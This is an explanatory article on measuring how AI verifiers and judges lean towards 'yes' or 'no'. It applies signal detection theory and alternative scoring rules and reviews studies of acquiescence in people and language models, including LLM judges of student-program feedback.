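
Each of the two acceptance rates depends both on how well the verifier can tell right answers from wrong ones and on how readily it says "yes". Signal detection theory separates these two factors. It assumes that the verifier has some amount of evidence for each proposed answer and says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, the criterion c. The evidence varies from item to item along a bell curve centred on d′/2 for right answers and on −d′/2 for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The distance between the two centres, d′ ("d prime"), is the verifier's sensitivity.

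With Φ for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point, the model implies

t = Φ(d′/2 − c) and f = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

*Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same equations for a memory test in which people say whether they have seen an item before. To work backwards from the rates, let z be the inverse of Φ, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then, as Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, write them,

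d′ = z(t) − z(f) and c = −½ × [z(t) + z(f)]

In the example, z(96%) is 1.75 and z(75%) is 0.67, which gives a sensitivity of about 1.08 and a criterion of about −1.21. A criterion of zero is neutral, and a negative one means the verifier leans towards "yes".

The equations also predict that if the leaning disappeared (c = 0) and the sensitivity stayed the same, the verifier would accept 70.5% of right answers and 29.5% of wrong ones, making its accuracy 70.5% at any base rate. Its accuracy would rise by 10 points on a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers but fall by 20 points on the original test. A developer who picks verifiers by their accuracy on mostly right answers will therefore prefer the one with the leaning.

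At a base rate of 92.5%, the criterion that gives the highest accuracy is −2.33, which is further towards "yes" than the verifier's own. Even then, accuracy would be only 92.6%, barely above the 92.5% from always answering "yes". Leaning towards "yes" can be reasonable when most of the answers in a test are right, provided that false acceptances and false rejections are equally harmful. If a false acceptance does more harm, as it might when nobody checks the work again, a stricter criterion is better even though it lowers accuracy.

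Models respond to information about the base rate. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models whether German texts were by a human or an AI, and told them that either 20% or 80% came from an AI. The higher figure moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24 it could not move, because the model gave nearly every text the same answer at either figure. Sensitivity changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. However, compared with an ideal observer who took the stated share at face value, models without assistant training adjusted too little, and five of the six assistant versions adjusted too much. The order of the two answer options also moved the criterion, so a value of −1.21 describes a model with a particular prompt.

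The criterion also combines different kinds of leaning. A model may need little evidence before it accepts something, or it may favour the word "yes". Dong and colleagues separated these by asking whether using a tool was wise and, in other wordings, whether it was a mistake, so the same judgment required the opposite word. In four of the 16 models tested this way, a preference for one word accounted for most of the leaning.

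### A different account of the same two rates

The know-or-guess model can accommodate a leaning too, if guesses no longer have to be even. Suppose that a verifier knows the correct verdict on a share k of the items and says "yes" to a share g of the rest. Then

t = k + (1 − k) × g and f = (1 − k) × g

Subtracting f from t gives k, whatever the value of g. The example verifier would be able to determine the correct verdict for 21% of the items and would say "yes" to 94.9% of the rest.

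The know-or-guess model fits the two rates as well as signal detection theory does, but it predicts a different result if the leaning is removed. If the verifier guessed "yes" and "no" equally often, it would accept 60.5% of right answers and 39.5% of wrong ones. Its accuracy on a balanced test would still be 60.5%, whereas signal detection theory predicts 70.5%. The predictions differ because the know-or-guess model assumes the verifier has no evidence when it guesses, so guessing differently can't help, whereas signal detection theory assumes it has weak evidence about every item and loses accuracy by saying "yes" too readily.

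One pair of rates cannot show which account is closer to the truth. A tester has to vary the criterion, for instance by using different prompts, and see how t and f change together. The know-or-guess model predicts that they will rise and fall by equal amounts, while signal detection theory predicts that plotting t against f will give a curve.

### Language models as signal detectors

*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, March 2026) tested how well the theory fits language models. Three small and fairly old models (Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its base version and Mistral-7B-Instruct) each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, for a total of 168,000 answers. The models did not judge proposed answers or give yes/no verdicts. Instead, the "evidence" was the average log-probability that a model gave to the tokens in its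 own answer, and the study measured how well this separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

In experiments with people, changing the rewards for the two kinds of correct response shifts the criterion without changing sensitivity. Cacioli predicted that changing the temperature would do the same for models. The criterion did shift, from about −2.9 at the lowest temperature to about −1.4 at the highest. But the separation between right and wrong answers also increased. The probability that a random right answer has more evidence than a random wrong one, a standard measure of this separation, rose by 0.071 to 0.146. This rise does not reflect greater knowledge, since the base model's accuracy on one set of questions fell from 59.2% to 33.6%. Temperature changes which answer the model gives as well as how probable that answer is, so it can't be used to adjust only the criterion.

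Cacioli also compares Mistral with the Llama assistant to show that the theory detects differences that an ordinary measure of calibration misses. Mistral had the higher estimated sensitivity, at 1.97 against 1.39, and a criterion further towards confidence. The example is weak because regrouping the confidence levels reduces Mistral's estimate to between 1.45 and 1.59, and the probability measure, which doesn't assume bell curves, puts Mistral below Llama, at 0.713 against 0.773.

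The comparison between Llama's two versions is more convincing. Their sensitivities were almost the same (1.39 for the assistant and 1.45 for the base model), but their criteria differed more (−2.40 and −1.92, respectively). The extra training seems to have changed how confidently the model answered much more than how well its confidence distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones.

In all 42 combinations of model, temperature and question set, the evidence for right answers varied more than the evidence for wrong ones, but the formulas for d′ and c assume equal variation. If the same holds when models judge proposed answers, a d′ calculated from one pair of rates will change somewhat when the criterion moves, and the example's 1.08 is only approximate.

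### Scoring rules that do not reward constant agreement

The simplest remedy is balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracy on right answers and the accuracy on wrong ones. In the example, it is (96% + 25%) ÷ 2 = 60.5%. This equals the plain accuracy on a test with as many right answers as wrong ones, so a tester can either balance the test or calculate the mean afterwards. Calculating the mean from the original 4,000 items uses all of them, but the accuracy on wrong answers is based on only 300.

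Balancing prevents a verifier that can't tell right answers from wrong ones from scoring above 50% by leaning towards one verdict, but it doesn't remove the leaning. On a balanced test, the example verifier still accepts 85.5% of all proposed answers, and 37.5% of its verdicts are false acceptances while only 2% are false rejections. Balanced accuracy also doesn't show which way a model leans. Dong and colleagues describe two models on a test of when to call a tool (an outside program that a model can use). Gemma-2-9b had a balanced accuracy of 0.65 and Phi-3.5-mini had 0.64, but Gemma rarely called the tool, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

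The all-or-nothing grading that Chandak and colleagues used for multiple-choice options also works for matched pairs of one right and one wrong version, with credit given only when both verdicts are correct. A verifier that always agrees scores 0%, because it fails on the wrong version in every pair. Random guessing scores 25%. The example verifier scores 24% if its verdicts on the two versions are independent. If they aren't, its score can still only fall between 21% and 25%, and the upper limit is 25% because it rejects only a quarter of the wrong versions.

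That gives the verifier the same score as a coin flipper, although it has some ability to tell right from wrong. Paired scoring loses information whenever a verifier says "yes" to both versions but is more confident about the right one. Dong and colleagues built matched questions that can reveal this difference in confidence. For example, a humidifier helps in a very dry room but does harm in a dangerously wet one, so the two questions have opposite answers. A model that ignores the state of the room prefers "yes" equally in both cases, while a model that is merely permissive may say "yes" twice but prefer it more strongly for the dry room. If the tester can read the probability of "yes" and only checks which version has the higher one, the leaning no longer affects the score. Signal detection theory predicts that the example verifier would rank about 78% of pairs correctly.

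The third option is to report the lower of the two accuracies, which *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) calls the competence floor. The table compares these scores for the example verifier, one with the same sensitivity but a neutral criterion, and two with zero sensitivity. The paired scores assume independent verdicts.

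| Score | Example verifier | Same sensitivity, no leaning | Always "yes" | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 92.5% of answers right | 90.7% | 70.5% | 92.5% | 50% |
| Balanced accuracy | 60.5% | 70.5% | 50% | 50% |
| Both versions of a pair correct | 24% | 49.7% | 0% | 25% |
| Lower of the two accuracies | 25% | 70.5% | 0% | 50% |

Only balanced accuracy ranks the example verifier above a coin flipper without rewarding constant agreement. The paired score and the lower of the two accuracies penalise the leaning itself, which is useful if a verifier has to catch errors, but means that these scores don't measure sensitivity. With few items, the lower of the two accuracies also tends to be too low by chance. For a coin flipper tested on 50 right and 50 wrong answers, it would average about 46% instead of 50%.

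A model that always says "yes" should have a sensitivity (d′) of zero, but d′ can't be calculated directly because z(100%) is infinite. The usual solution is to add 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of items before calculating each rate. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this adjustment for people guessing whether a teammate is an AI. On a balanced test, the adjustment gives an always-"yes" model a d′ of zero. On the example's 3,700 right and 300 wrong answers, it gives a d′ of about 0.71, only because it affects the smaller group more.

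### The competence floor in practice

Hasan and colleagues introduced the floor in July 2026 in a study of simple inferences about probability. For instance, if someone will probably come to a party, it follows that they might come, but the reverse doesn't follow. The benchmark has 14,320 prompts based on ten valid patterns of inference and three invalid ones. Some questions ask whether the conclusion is true and others whether it is false, which reverses the correct reply.

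This gives four groups of questions: valid and invalid inferences, each in a positive and a negated form. Hasan and colleagues average the scores for the two groups in which "yes" is correct and, separately, for the two in which "no" is correct. The floor is the lower of these two averages. They chose it over the mean because a high average for one answer can hide a very low average for the other.

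Only nine of the 29 models had a floor above the coin flipper's 0.5. The best was Gemma 4 31B at 0.675, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.642. The smallest Qwen 3 model is the clearest example of the problem with plain accuracy. It scored 54.8% overall, but averaged 93.8% where "yes" was correct and 9.5% where "no" was correct.

For the strongest models, however, a low floor does not necessarily mean a leaning. Gemma 4 31B was right on 97.7% of valid and 98.0% of invalid inferences when the question was positive, but its floor is much lower because it got only 37.2% of the negated questions about invalid inferences right. Some of those questions were ambiguous in ordinary English, such as "Does it not follow that ...?", which can sound like an invitation to agree. Accuracy on that wording was 29.2% across all models, compared with 48.8% to 58.4% on the other negated wordings.

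Leaving out the negated questions doesn't change the broader result. Ten of the 29 models then exceed 0.5, and the smallest Qwen 3 model still rejects only 3% of invalid inferences. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could and took the first word of the reply as the verdict, so the scores measure quick judgments.

### Choosing the wrong answers

All of these scores depend on which wrong answers the tester proposes, because f depends on those answers as well as on the verifier. If the tester replaces half of the wrong answers in the example with absurd ones, and the verifier accepts only 5% of those, the false acceptance rate falls from 75% to 40% and balanced accuracy rises from 60.5% to 78%. The estimated sensitivity almost doubles, to 2.0, and the criterion moves from −1.21 to −0.75. The verifier appears more able and less inclined to agree, although it would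 still accept 75% of the plausible wrong answers.

Cacioli's study gives the most direct evidence of how large this effect can be. In a separate analysis, the models assigned probabilities to given answers instead of generating their own. Sensitivity was close to zero in most conditions when the wrong answers were the model's own, and between 1.7 and 3.4 when they were random wrong answers. If a model compares a right answer with a wrong one, sensitivity near zero means it ranks the right answer first about half the time, while sensitivity of 1.7 to 3.4 means it does so about 89% to 99% of the time.

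These figures probably overstate the effect on verdicts. A model gives a high probability to its own wording, which favours its errors over right answers that someone else phrased. This may affect a model less when it reads a proposed answer and replies "True" or "False". Still, the figures show that a model can score very well on a task when the wrong answers are random, but no better than chance when they are its own mistakes.

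Small changes in wording also affect how often a model rejects an invalid inference. Hasan and colleagues tested models on the invalid inference that if two events are each probable, both will probably happen. Qwen 3 14B rejected the conclusion every time when the events were two people attending the same party, but only 4% of the time when they were one person attending an event and giving a presentation. The average difference across models was 12.8 points.

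Wrong answers from real systems are the natural choice for testing a verifier that will check such systems, but they make a high false acceptance rate harder to interpret, because the verifier may make some of the same mistakes. If the tester selects only errors that the verifier has already accepted, f will be close to 100% because of that selection. Random wrong answers make shared mistakes less likely, but they are also less likely to reveal a leaning towards "yes".

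The choice of wrong answers also affects the correction for reported quality. If the tester measured f on the easier mixture of wrong answers and then applied the formula to work whose errors were all plausible, the result would be (94.425% − 40%) ÷ (96% − 40%) = 97.2%, which is further from the true 92.5% than the uncorrected 94.4%. The wrong answers in the calibration set must therefore resemble the errors in the work under review, and a tester who switches systems may have to collect new ones.

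## Whether language models lean towards "yes" or "no"

Most studies that looked for a bias towards "yes" or "no" in language models found one, but its direction differed between models, and often between two prompts given to the same model. Models learn from text that people wrote, but they don't consistently share people's tendency to say "yes", which researchers have studied for more than eighty years.

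### Acquiescence in people

In 1942 the psychologist Lee Cronbach noticed that some people chose "true" more often than others on a true/false test, as the online book chapter *Acquiescence Bias* recounts. Psychologists at first connected this tendency, called acquiescence, with guessing. According to Messick's *The Psychology of Acquiescence* (1966), they thought people differed consistently in how likely they were to agree with items they couldn't answer. In the know-or-guess model, an acquiescent person would say "true" to more than half of the items they don't know.

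Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, collected the evidence from surveys, which takes several forms:

- Across ten studies, an average of 52% of people agreed with a statement, but only 42% disagreed with its opposite.
- Across seven studies, 22% agreed with both a statement and its reversal, while 10% disagreed with both.
- Across eight studies, 14% more people agreed with a statement than chose the same view when the question offered both views.

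He puts the average effect at about 10% and reports a similar effect for true/false and yes/no questions. This figure is rough, partly because the comparisons don't measure quite the same thing. If acquiescence adds equally to agreement with a statement and with its opposite, the 10-point gap between 52% and 42% is twice the effect on a single question, which is then only 5 points. The gap in the third comparison includes the effect only once, and it is 14 points.

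The effect also appears when questions have right answers. People answer factual true/false questions correctly more often when the right answer is "true", and when they say they are guessing, they choose "true" more often than "false".

Psychologists have mostly attributed acquiescence to an agreeable personality, and sociologists to deference to an interviewer of higher status. Krosnick prefers a third explanation, "satisficing", which means settling for a good enough answer instead of working out the best one. People tend to look for reasons to agree before reasons to disagree, so someone who stops early will agree. This fits the finding that acquiescence is more common when questions are hard, when people are tired and when testers encourage them to guess. However, people who hold their opinions with less confidence don't acquiesce more, which satisficing doesn't explain.

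### Asking the reverse question

If a person says "yes" to most statements, they may lean towards "yes", or most of the statements may be true. A tester can tell which by also asking about the opposite of each statement. A consistent respondent says "yes" to one and "no" to the other, whichever is true. Someone who leans towards "yes" will sometimes say "yes" to both, and someone who leans towards "no" will sometimes say "no" to both.

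The result can be put as a single number:

excess of "yes" = share of "yes" to the statements + share of "yes" to their opposites − 100%

This measure always equals the share of pairs with two "yes" replies minus the share with two "no" replies. It is zero for a respondent who always gives opposite answers to the two versions and also for one who flips a coin, so it measures leaning, not ability. The same people don't need to see both versions. *Do True-False Question Variants Create Bias?* (Jenkins, 2025) describes engineering tests in which 33 questions were written as both a true statement and a corresponding false one, spread over different versions of each test.

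When a test for this leaning uses pairs of opposite statements, exactly one statement in each pair must be true. "The car is red" and "the car is blue" can both be false, so a person who rejects both doesn't show a leaning towards "no".

Reversing the claim in a question doesn't show whether a model leans towards agreeing or just favours the word "yes". Either tendency may explain why a model answers "yes" both when asked whether it agrees that a clause is valid and when asked whether it agrees that the clause is void. Asking "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" helps to tell them apart, because agreeing that the clause is valid now requires "no". Dong and colleagues' reworded questions about tools worked in the same way. However, the question is more complicated, and a model that misreads "disagree" as "agree" will fail to reverse its answer for a reason unrelated to either tendency.

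### Early tests on opinions and personality

Some of the first evidence on models came from personality questionnaires, which already contain statements with opposite meanings. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave models 50 such statements to rate from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). They reversed the scores for statements such as "I am introverted", so that a consistent respondent would score about the same on the reversed and unreversed statements, and then took the difference between the two. A program that always replied "agree" would score 5 on the unreversed statements and 1 on the reversed ones, a difference of 4.

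GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5 for acquiescence. This corresponds to an average reply of 3.75 (3 is neutral) across the two kinds of statement, before any answers are reversed. GPT-4 scored 0.6, which was higher than the scores of 89% of people in a sample of about a million but not statistically significant. The people averaged close to zero, so human acquiescence also varies between questionnaires.

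Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, took 176 opinion questions that offered two views, such as whether the United States was more united or more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak, and rewrote each as a leading question beginning with words like "Wouldn't you agree". They sampled 50 replies to each version from nine models and measured how much more often a model chose the suggested view when the question was leading.

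When questions were reworded with "Wouldn't you agree", the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chose the suggested answer 7.3 points more often on average, and Solar, a further-trained version of the same model, chose it 18.5 points more often. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chose it 11.9 points less often. These shifts are hard to attribute to acquiescence, because changes that people ignore had similar effects. Swapping letters inside words, while leaving the original question otherwise unchanged, also shifted the 13-billion model's answers by 11.9 points on average. "Wouldn't you agree" is also a poor test because it isn't always clear whether "yes" or "no" expresses agreement with a negative question.

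### Five wordings of the same legal question

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, ran a much larger test with plainer wordings. He asked five models 7,602 questions about legal texts, taken from nine tasks. Seven of the tasks were in English, one in German and one in Polish. Some needed little legal knowledge, such as deciding whether a sentence was a definition. Each question came in five wordings, all asking for a one-word reply. For a contract clause, they were:

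- Neutral: what kind of clause is this, "Valid" or "Void"?
- Yes/no: is this clause valid?
- Agreement: do you agree that this clause is valid?
- Negated agreement: don't you agree that this clause is valid?
- Disagreement: do you disagree that this clause is valid?

In English, models favoured "valid" less in the yes/no and agreement wordings than in the neutral one, the opposite of what acquiescence would cause. Replies equivalent to "void" rose by between 31% and 203% when the neutral question became a yes/no question. Mistral Small had the largest percentage increase, from a low starting count of 690 to 2,088 out of 3,394.

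Braun then looked at the disagreement wording, where "no" means that the clause is valid. If the models had become more inclined to reject clauses, they should have said "yes" more often here. He reports that "no" answers increased in four of the five models, by 6% to 292%, and fell only in Llama 3.3 70B. He concludes that the models lean towards the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement.

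His own counts don't support that conclusion. The increases come from comparing "no" in the disagreement wording with "void", the second option in the neutral wording, although these replies have opposite meanings. For Llama 3.1 8B, the comparison is between 1,390 "no" replies and 479 "void" replies. "No" has the same meaning as the first neutral option, which the model chose 2,915 times. Compared with that count, "no" fell by 52%, and it fell in the other four models too.

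The table groups the English replies by meaning. Each figure is the percentage of replies that reject the first option, calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Neutral: second option | Yes/no: "no" | Agreement: "no" | Disagreement: "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.1 | 41.0 | 32.9 | 59.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20.3 | 61.5 | 58.3 | 78.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 12.1 | 29.3 | 24.7 | 52.7 |
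| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.9 | 62.8 | 62.0 | 92.1 |
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 63.2 | 58.2 | 56.5 |

All five models rejected the first option more often in each of these wordings than in the neutral one. In the last column, rejecting it meant saying "yes" to the disagreement question, and each model did so more than half of the time. A leaning towards the word "no" would have lowered these figures. The simplest description is that the models leaned towards disagreeing, since they became more likely to reject the proposed label when the question named only one.

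Even that depends on the neutral wording being unbiased, and it always named the same option first. A model that favours the first option it reads would choose "valid" too often with this wording, so the later rise in rejections would partly be a correction of that bias. A few results also suggest that some of the extra rejections were correct. On a task about confidentiality agreements, Mistral Small had wrongly chosen the first option 40 times, and a wording that produced more "no" replies raised its accuracy. Llama 3.3 70B had made only nine such errors on a task about non-compete clauses, where the same change lowered its accuracy.

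Comparing the agreement and disagreement wordings with each other avoids the neutral baseline altogether. Applying the formula for the excess of "yes" to this pair gives, in percentage points:

| Model | English | German | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +26.2 | −4.0 | +27.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | +20.1 | −14.6 | +17.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +28.0 | +16.2 | +6.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30.1 | +33.9 | +62.1 |
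| GPT-4o | −1.7 | −0.1 | +31.6 |

In English, four of the five models answered "yes" to both the agreement and the disagreement question about a clause considerably more often than they answered "no" to both. The clearest case is Llama 3.3 70B in Polish, which answered "yes" to 71% of the agreement questions and 91% of the disagreement questions, and therefore to both questions on at least 62% of the clauses.

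These figures could reflect a preference for "yes", but there are other possible causes. The instruction always named "Yes" before "No", so a preference for whichever reply comes first would produce the same pattern. Overlooking the "dis-" might also explain part of the result for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma in English, since both said "yes" to most questions of either kind. It can't explain the result for Mistral Small, whose share of "yes" replies rose from 42% to 78% when the question changed. Braun published the individual replies, so someone could check how often each model reversed its verdict on the same clause.

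In English, inviting the models to agree made them say "yes" slightly more often, as it would with people. Every model said "yes" more often to "do you agree" than to the plain yes/no question, by 1 to 8 points, and "don't you agree" added another 4 to 8 points. Even so, the models accepted the first option less often than they had with the neutral wording.

Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish. Changing from the neutral to the yes/no wording raised Llama 3.1 8B's rejections in German from 41% to 95%, but lowered GPT-4o's from 83% to 63%. The difference from English could be due to the task rather than the language, because the German and Polish questions each came from a single task, identifying invalid or unfair contract terms, which was not among the English tasks. Since all of the texts are legal and each wording had only one version, the exact percentages may not apply to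 other material.

### Questions about everyday facts

Bhatt and Ivanova (2025), in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, kept the form of the question fixed and varied the model and the subject. They tested 16 models from four families (Falcon, Qwen, MPT and OLMo). Half were base models, and the other half were the same models after instruction tuning, which is further training that teaches a model to follow requests.

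One set of 2,100 questions was about general knowledge, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun, or whether a trolley does. In another set of 2,056, each question came after a description of a situation. For example, the model read that Chao is making Yan's job easier and had to answer whether Chao is helping Yan. "Yes" was correct for half of the questions in each set, so the researchers could measure the leaning towards "yes" as the number of "yes" replies minus the number of "no" replies, divided by the number of questions. This measure runs from −1 (every reply is "no") to +1 (every reply is "yes").

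When the prompt had no instruction or examples, all four model families leaned towards "yes" on general knowledge, but three of them (MPT, Qwen and OLMo) leaned towards "no" on questions about a situation described in the prompt. Adding an instruction and two solved examples, one for each reply, switched MPT from "yes" to "no" on general knowledge and reversed Falcon's direction on the questions about situations. The four models within each family, though, leaned the same way on a given set of questions with a given prompt, regardless of size or instruction tuning.

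Instruction tuning reduced the leaning on average. It fell by about 0.15 to 0.17 in three of the four combinations of prompt and question set, but by only 0.04 in the fourth, which asked questions about situations without giving solved examples. Solved examples in the prompt reduced the leaning in every model family except MPT.

Bhatt and Ivanova used language models to investigate why people tend to say "yes". If people do so because "yes" is the more common reply in the language they hear, a model trained on human text should pick up the same habit. If the cause is politeness or social pressure, the model need not pick it up. The models did not consistently lean towards "yes", so the researchers favour the social explanation. This inference is reasonable but not strong, because the text the models learned from may differ a good deal from the conversations in which children learn to answer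 questions.

The researchers also tried to correct the leaning by measuring how much a model prefers "yes" or "no" with no question in front of it, and subtracting this preference from its replies. If the leaning came only from how common the words are, this should have removed it. Instead, the correction left almost half of the average leaning in place in one case and reversed its direction in the other three. In one of those three, the new leaning was slightly larger than the old one. The correction also reduced average accuracy by 13% on the general-knowledge questions without examples.

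The other correction used questions from the same set. The researchers measured the average difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 80% of the questions, then shifted the replies to the remaining 20% to bring the average difference to zero. This removed 91% to 106% of the average leaning and raised average accuracy by 1% to 7%. It works because the tester knows that half of the correct replies are "yes". The same correction would push a good verifier towards rejecting answers in a batch where most are right.

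### Moving the criterion with a prompt

If these shifts are changes in the criterion, they should not affect sensitivity. We can test this with Laubrock's human-or-AI experiments, although the replies weren't "yes" and "no".

The prediction held approximately. Reversing the order in which the question named the two replies changed the criterion by 0.78 and sensitivity by 0.16 on average. Adding a sentence about the share of AI texts, whatever share it gave, changed the criterion by 0.42 and sensitivity by 0.13. The changes in sensitivity had no consistent direction. In the 14 comparisons where a model used both replies often enough to be informative, stating a higher share of AI texts reliably shifted the criterion in all 14 and sensitivity in only three.

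An average can hide how much the order of the replies affects a single model. On short chat messages, the base version of OLMo 2 called 89% of the texts AI-written with the replies in one order and 0% with them in the other. A tester who tried only one order would have reported an extreme leaning whose direction depended on an arbitrary choice of order.

The size of the response to a stated share varied just as much. Raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% should multiply the odds of "AI" by 16. In base models, it multiplied them by only 1.2 to 4.1. In the models that overreacted after post-training (the stages that turn a base model into an assistant), it multiplied them by between about 39 and 56,000, partly because post-training had made the odds more extreme in general. The factor also depended on wording, dropping from about 42,000 to about 270 for the smaller Gemma 3 model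 when the sentence named the human share first.

A remark such as "most of these answers are correct" can change how often a verifier accepts answers by an amount that has little to do with the information in the remark.

### When a model misreads the reversal

The reversed-question test assumes that a model understands the reversed version. Laubrock found base models that did not. He tested models on statements about geography, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", and negated ones, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". For each model, he calculated how strongly it preferred "True" to "False" and how well this preference separated true statements from false ones.

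The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5 judged the plain statements almost perfectly but answered "False" to nearly all the negated ones. A leaning towards "no" explains only part of this, which the verdicts alone would not show. A model that leans towards "False" but otherwise understands the statements should still prefer "True" more strongly for true statements than for false ones. OLMo 2's sensitivity implies that it did so in about 71% of pairs of a true and a false statement. For Apertus the figure is about 27%, which a leaning alone cannot explain because it is well below the 50% expected by chance.

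The models' internal activity contained the information needed to judge negated statements. Laubrock trained simple classifiers, called probes, on this activity, and they separated true negated statements from false ones perfectly. Another probe, trained only on statements without negation, labelled true negated statements false and false ones true. It appears to have learned whether the city and the country belong together. Bokaro and China don't, so the true statement that Bokaro is not in China looks false. The base models may have been using the same cue, but Laubrock didn't test whether their answers followed it item by item.

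Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations, fixed most of this problem. After this training, Apertus ranked every pair correctly and OLMo 2 ranked about 99% of them correctly. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 didn't have the problem, and OLMo 3 became very slightly worse with post-training.

The repair might come from practice during fine-tuning. Laubrock searched the fine-tuning data of the two repaired models and found thousands of requests to judge statements true or false, and many of those in Apertus's data were negated. He found no requests to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text, and post-training made the six models less sensitive on that task on average. Two tasks are too few to establish a connection between practice and sensitivity, and a keyword search can miss requests with unusual wording.

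Some much newer models also have trouble with negation, as Gemma 4 31B's low competence floor showed. It's therefore better, where possible, to reverse the content of a question without adding a "not", for instance by replacing "valid" with "void" or by proposing a different answer.

### What sets the direction

The evidence is strongest that the prompt and the task affect whether a model leans towards "yes" or "no", because researchers varied them while keeping the model the same. Two solved examples were enough to reverse MPT's leaning, and a short description of a situation reversed the leaning of three model families. The leaning also depends on the model, since GPT-4o had almost no excess of "yes" on the same English questions where Llama 3.3 70B had an excess of 30 points. The evidence on language is weaker because the tasks changed along with it, though GPT-4o had an excess of 32 points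 in Polish and none in German on two fairly similar tasks.

Training can set which reply a model favours, and when the model has little evidence it can use, small chance differences in training can apparently decide the direction. Laubrock fine-tuned the base version of OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 judgments of whether a person or an AI had written a news text. In one condition, the labels on these judgments were random, so the model could learn how to reply but not which reply was right. Across three runs that differed only in their random seed, the criterion ranged from −1.10, a clear leaning towards "AI", to +2.33, a strong leaning towards "human".

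Correct labels made the model almost perfect on other news texts from the same source and much better on newspaper articles and textbook summaries. But they pushed its sensitivity on short chat messages below chance, because the features that distinguish AI news from human news don't distinguish chat messages in the same way. A developer who trains a verifier on one kind of work can't assume that its verdicts will improve on another.

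Most of these measurements come from small or older models. The newest are the four commercial models that Laubrock tested in a pilot, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. These two had written the AI messages in the chat collection, and all four models judged the messages with five different prompts. No model identified more than 16% of the AI messages as AI-written with any prompt. GPT-5.4 identified at most 7% of its own messages as AI-written, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%.

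From these verdicts, the models seem unable to do the task. But they also rated their confidence, and Claude Opus 4.6's ratings ranked a random AI message above a random human one between 69% and 90% of the time, depending on the prompt. The model had useful evidence, but its criterion was so far towards "human" that the evidence rarely changed its verdict. This shows that a capable model can have a very strong leaning, but not which way these models lean when they check an answer, because this wasn't a yes/no test. A tester therefore has to measure the leaning with the same model, prompt and kind of material that will be used for verification.

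## How often models accept wrong work when they act as judges

When models judge other models' work, the mistake researchers report most often is accepting wrong work. In several studies, verifiers accepted more than half of the wrong work, although some judges reject too much.

### Comments on students' programs

The example verifier in the earlier calculations resembles the judges tested by Jain and colleagues. They started with 366 faulty Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments. Fourteen models wrote comments to help the students fix the programs, and then judged whether each comment was valid. Human experts labelled the 5,973 comments from six of the models. Of these, 453 (7.6%) were invalid because they gave wrong advice or referred to code that wasn't there.

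Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. They also tended to miss the same errors. More than a quarter of the invalid comments were accepted by all 14 judges (the paper gives both 26% and 29%), and the judges unanimously rejected only 2%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid comments (53.5%) but also accepted the smallest share of valid ones (83.8%). According to signal detection theory, its sensitivity is about 1.07, close to the example verifier's 1.08. If the theory is right, Gemini distinguished valid comments from invalid ones about as well as the example verifier did, but had a stricter threshold for accepting them. The know-or-guess model implies instead that Gemini knew the correct verdict for 37% of the comments, compared with 21% for the example verifier.

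When 92.5% of the comments are valid, a judge with Gemini's rates would accept about 81% of them, underestimating the valid share by more than 11 points. The example verifier, which is more lenient, would overestimate it by only 2 points. It is therefore the better choice for measuring the overall quality of these comments, although Gemini is better for catching bad ones.

Some of the leniency may come from the prompt. Jain and colleagues attributed the comments to a teaching assistant and included a worked example that ended with the verdict "valid". But they also warned that comments might be invalid and asked for an analysis before each verdict. They didn't test how these details affected the results.

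Some of the false rejections may also have occurred because the judges applied a stricter standard than the experts. The experts counted a comment as valid even if it only suggested an extra improvement or explained something unnecessarily, as 16% of the valid comments did. The prompt asked whether each comment accurately addressed the student's mistake, so a judge could reasonably reject such comments.

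### Combining the verdicts of several judges

Jain and colleagues tested how accurately several ways of combining verdicts estimated the share of a model's comments that were valid. The worst estimate from a single judge was 17.6 points too low. The judge estimated that 75.2% of Qwen Coder Plus's comments were valid, compared with 92.8% according to the human labels.

A majority vote, in which at least eight of the 14 judges had to call a comment valid, reduced the largest error to 14.8 points. Much of this error came from missing verdicts, which the vote treated as rejections, rather than from a bias towards agreeing. Judges gave no usable verdict in 9.7% of cases, often because their output didn't follow the required format. After the researchers recovered most of the missing verdicts, the largest error fell to 4.8 points. The majority still rejected only 19.2% of the invalid comments,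 because voting can't correct mistakes that most of the judges make.

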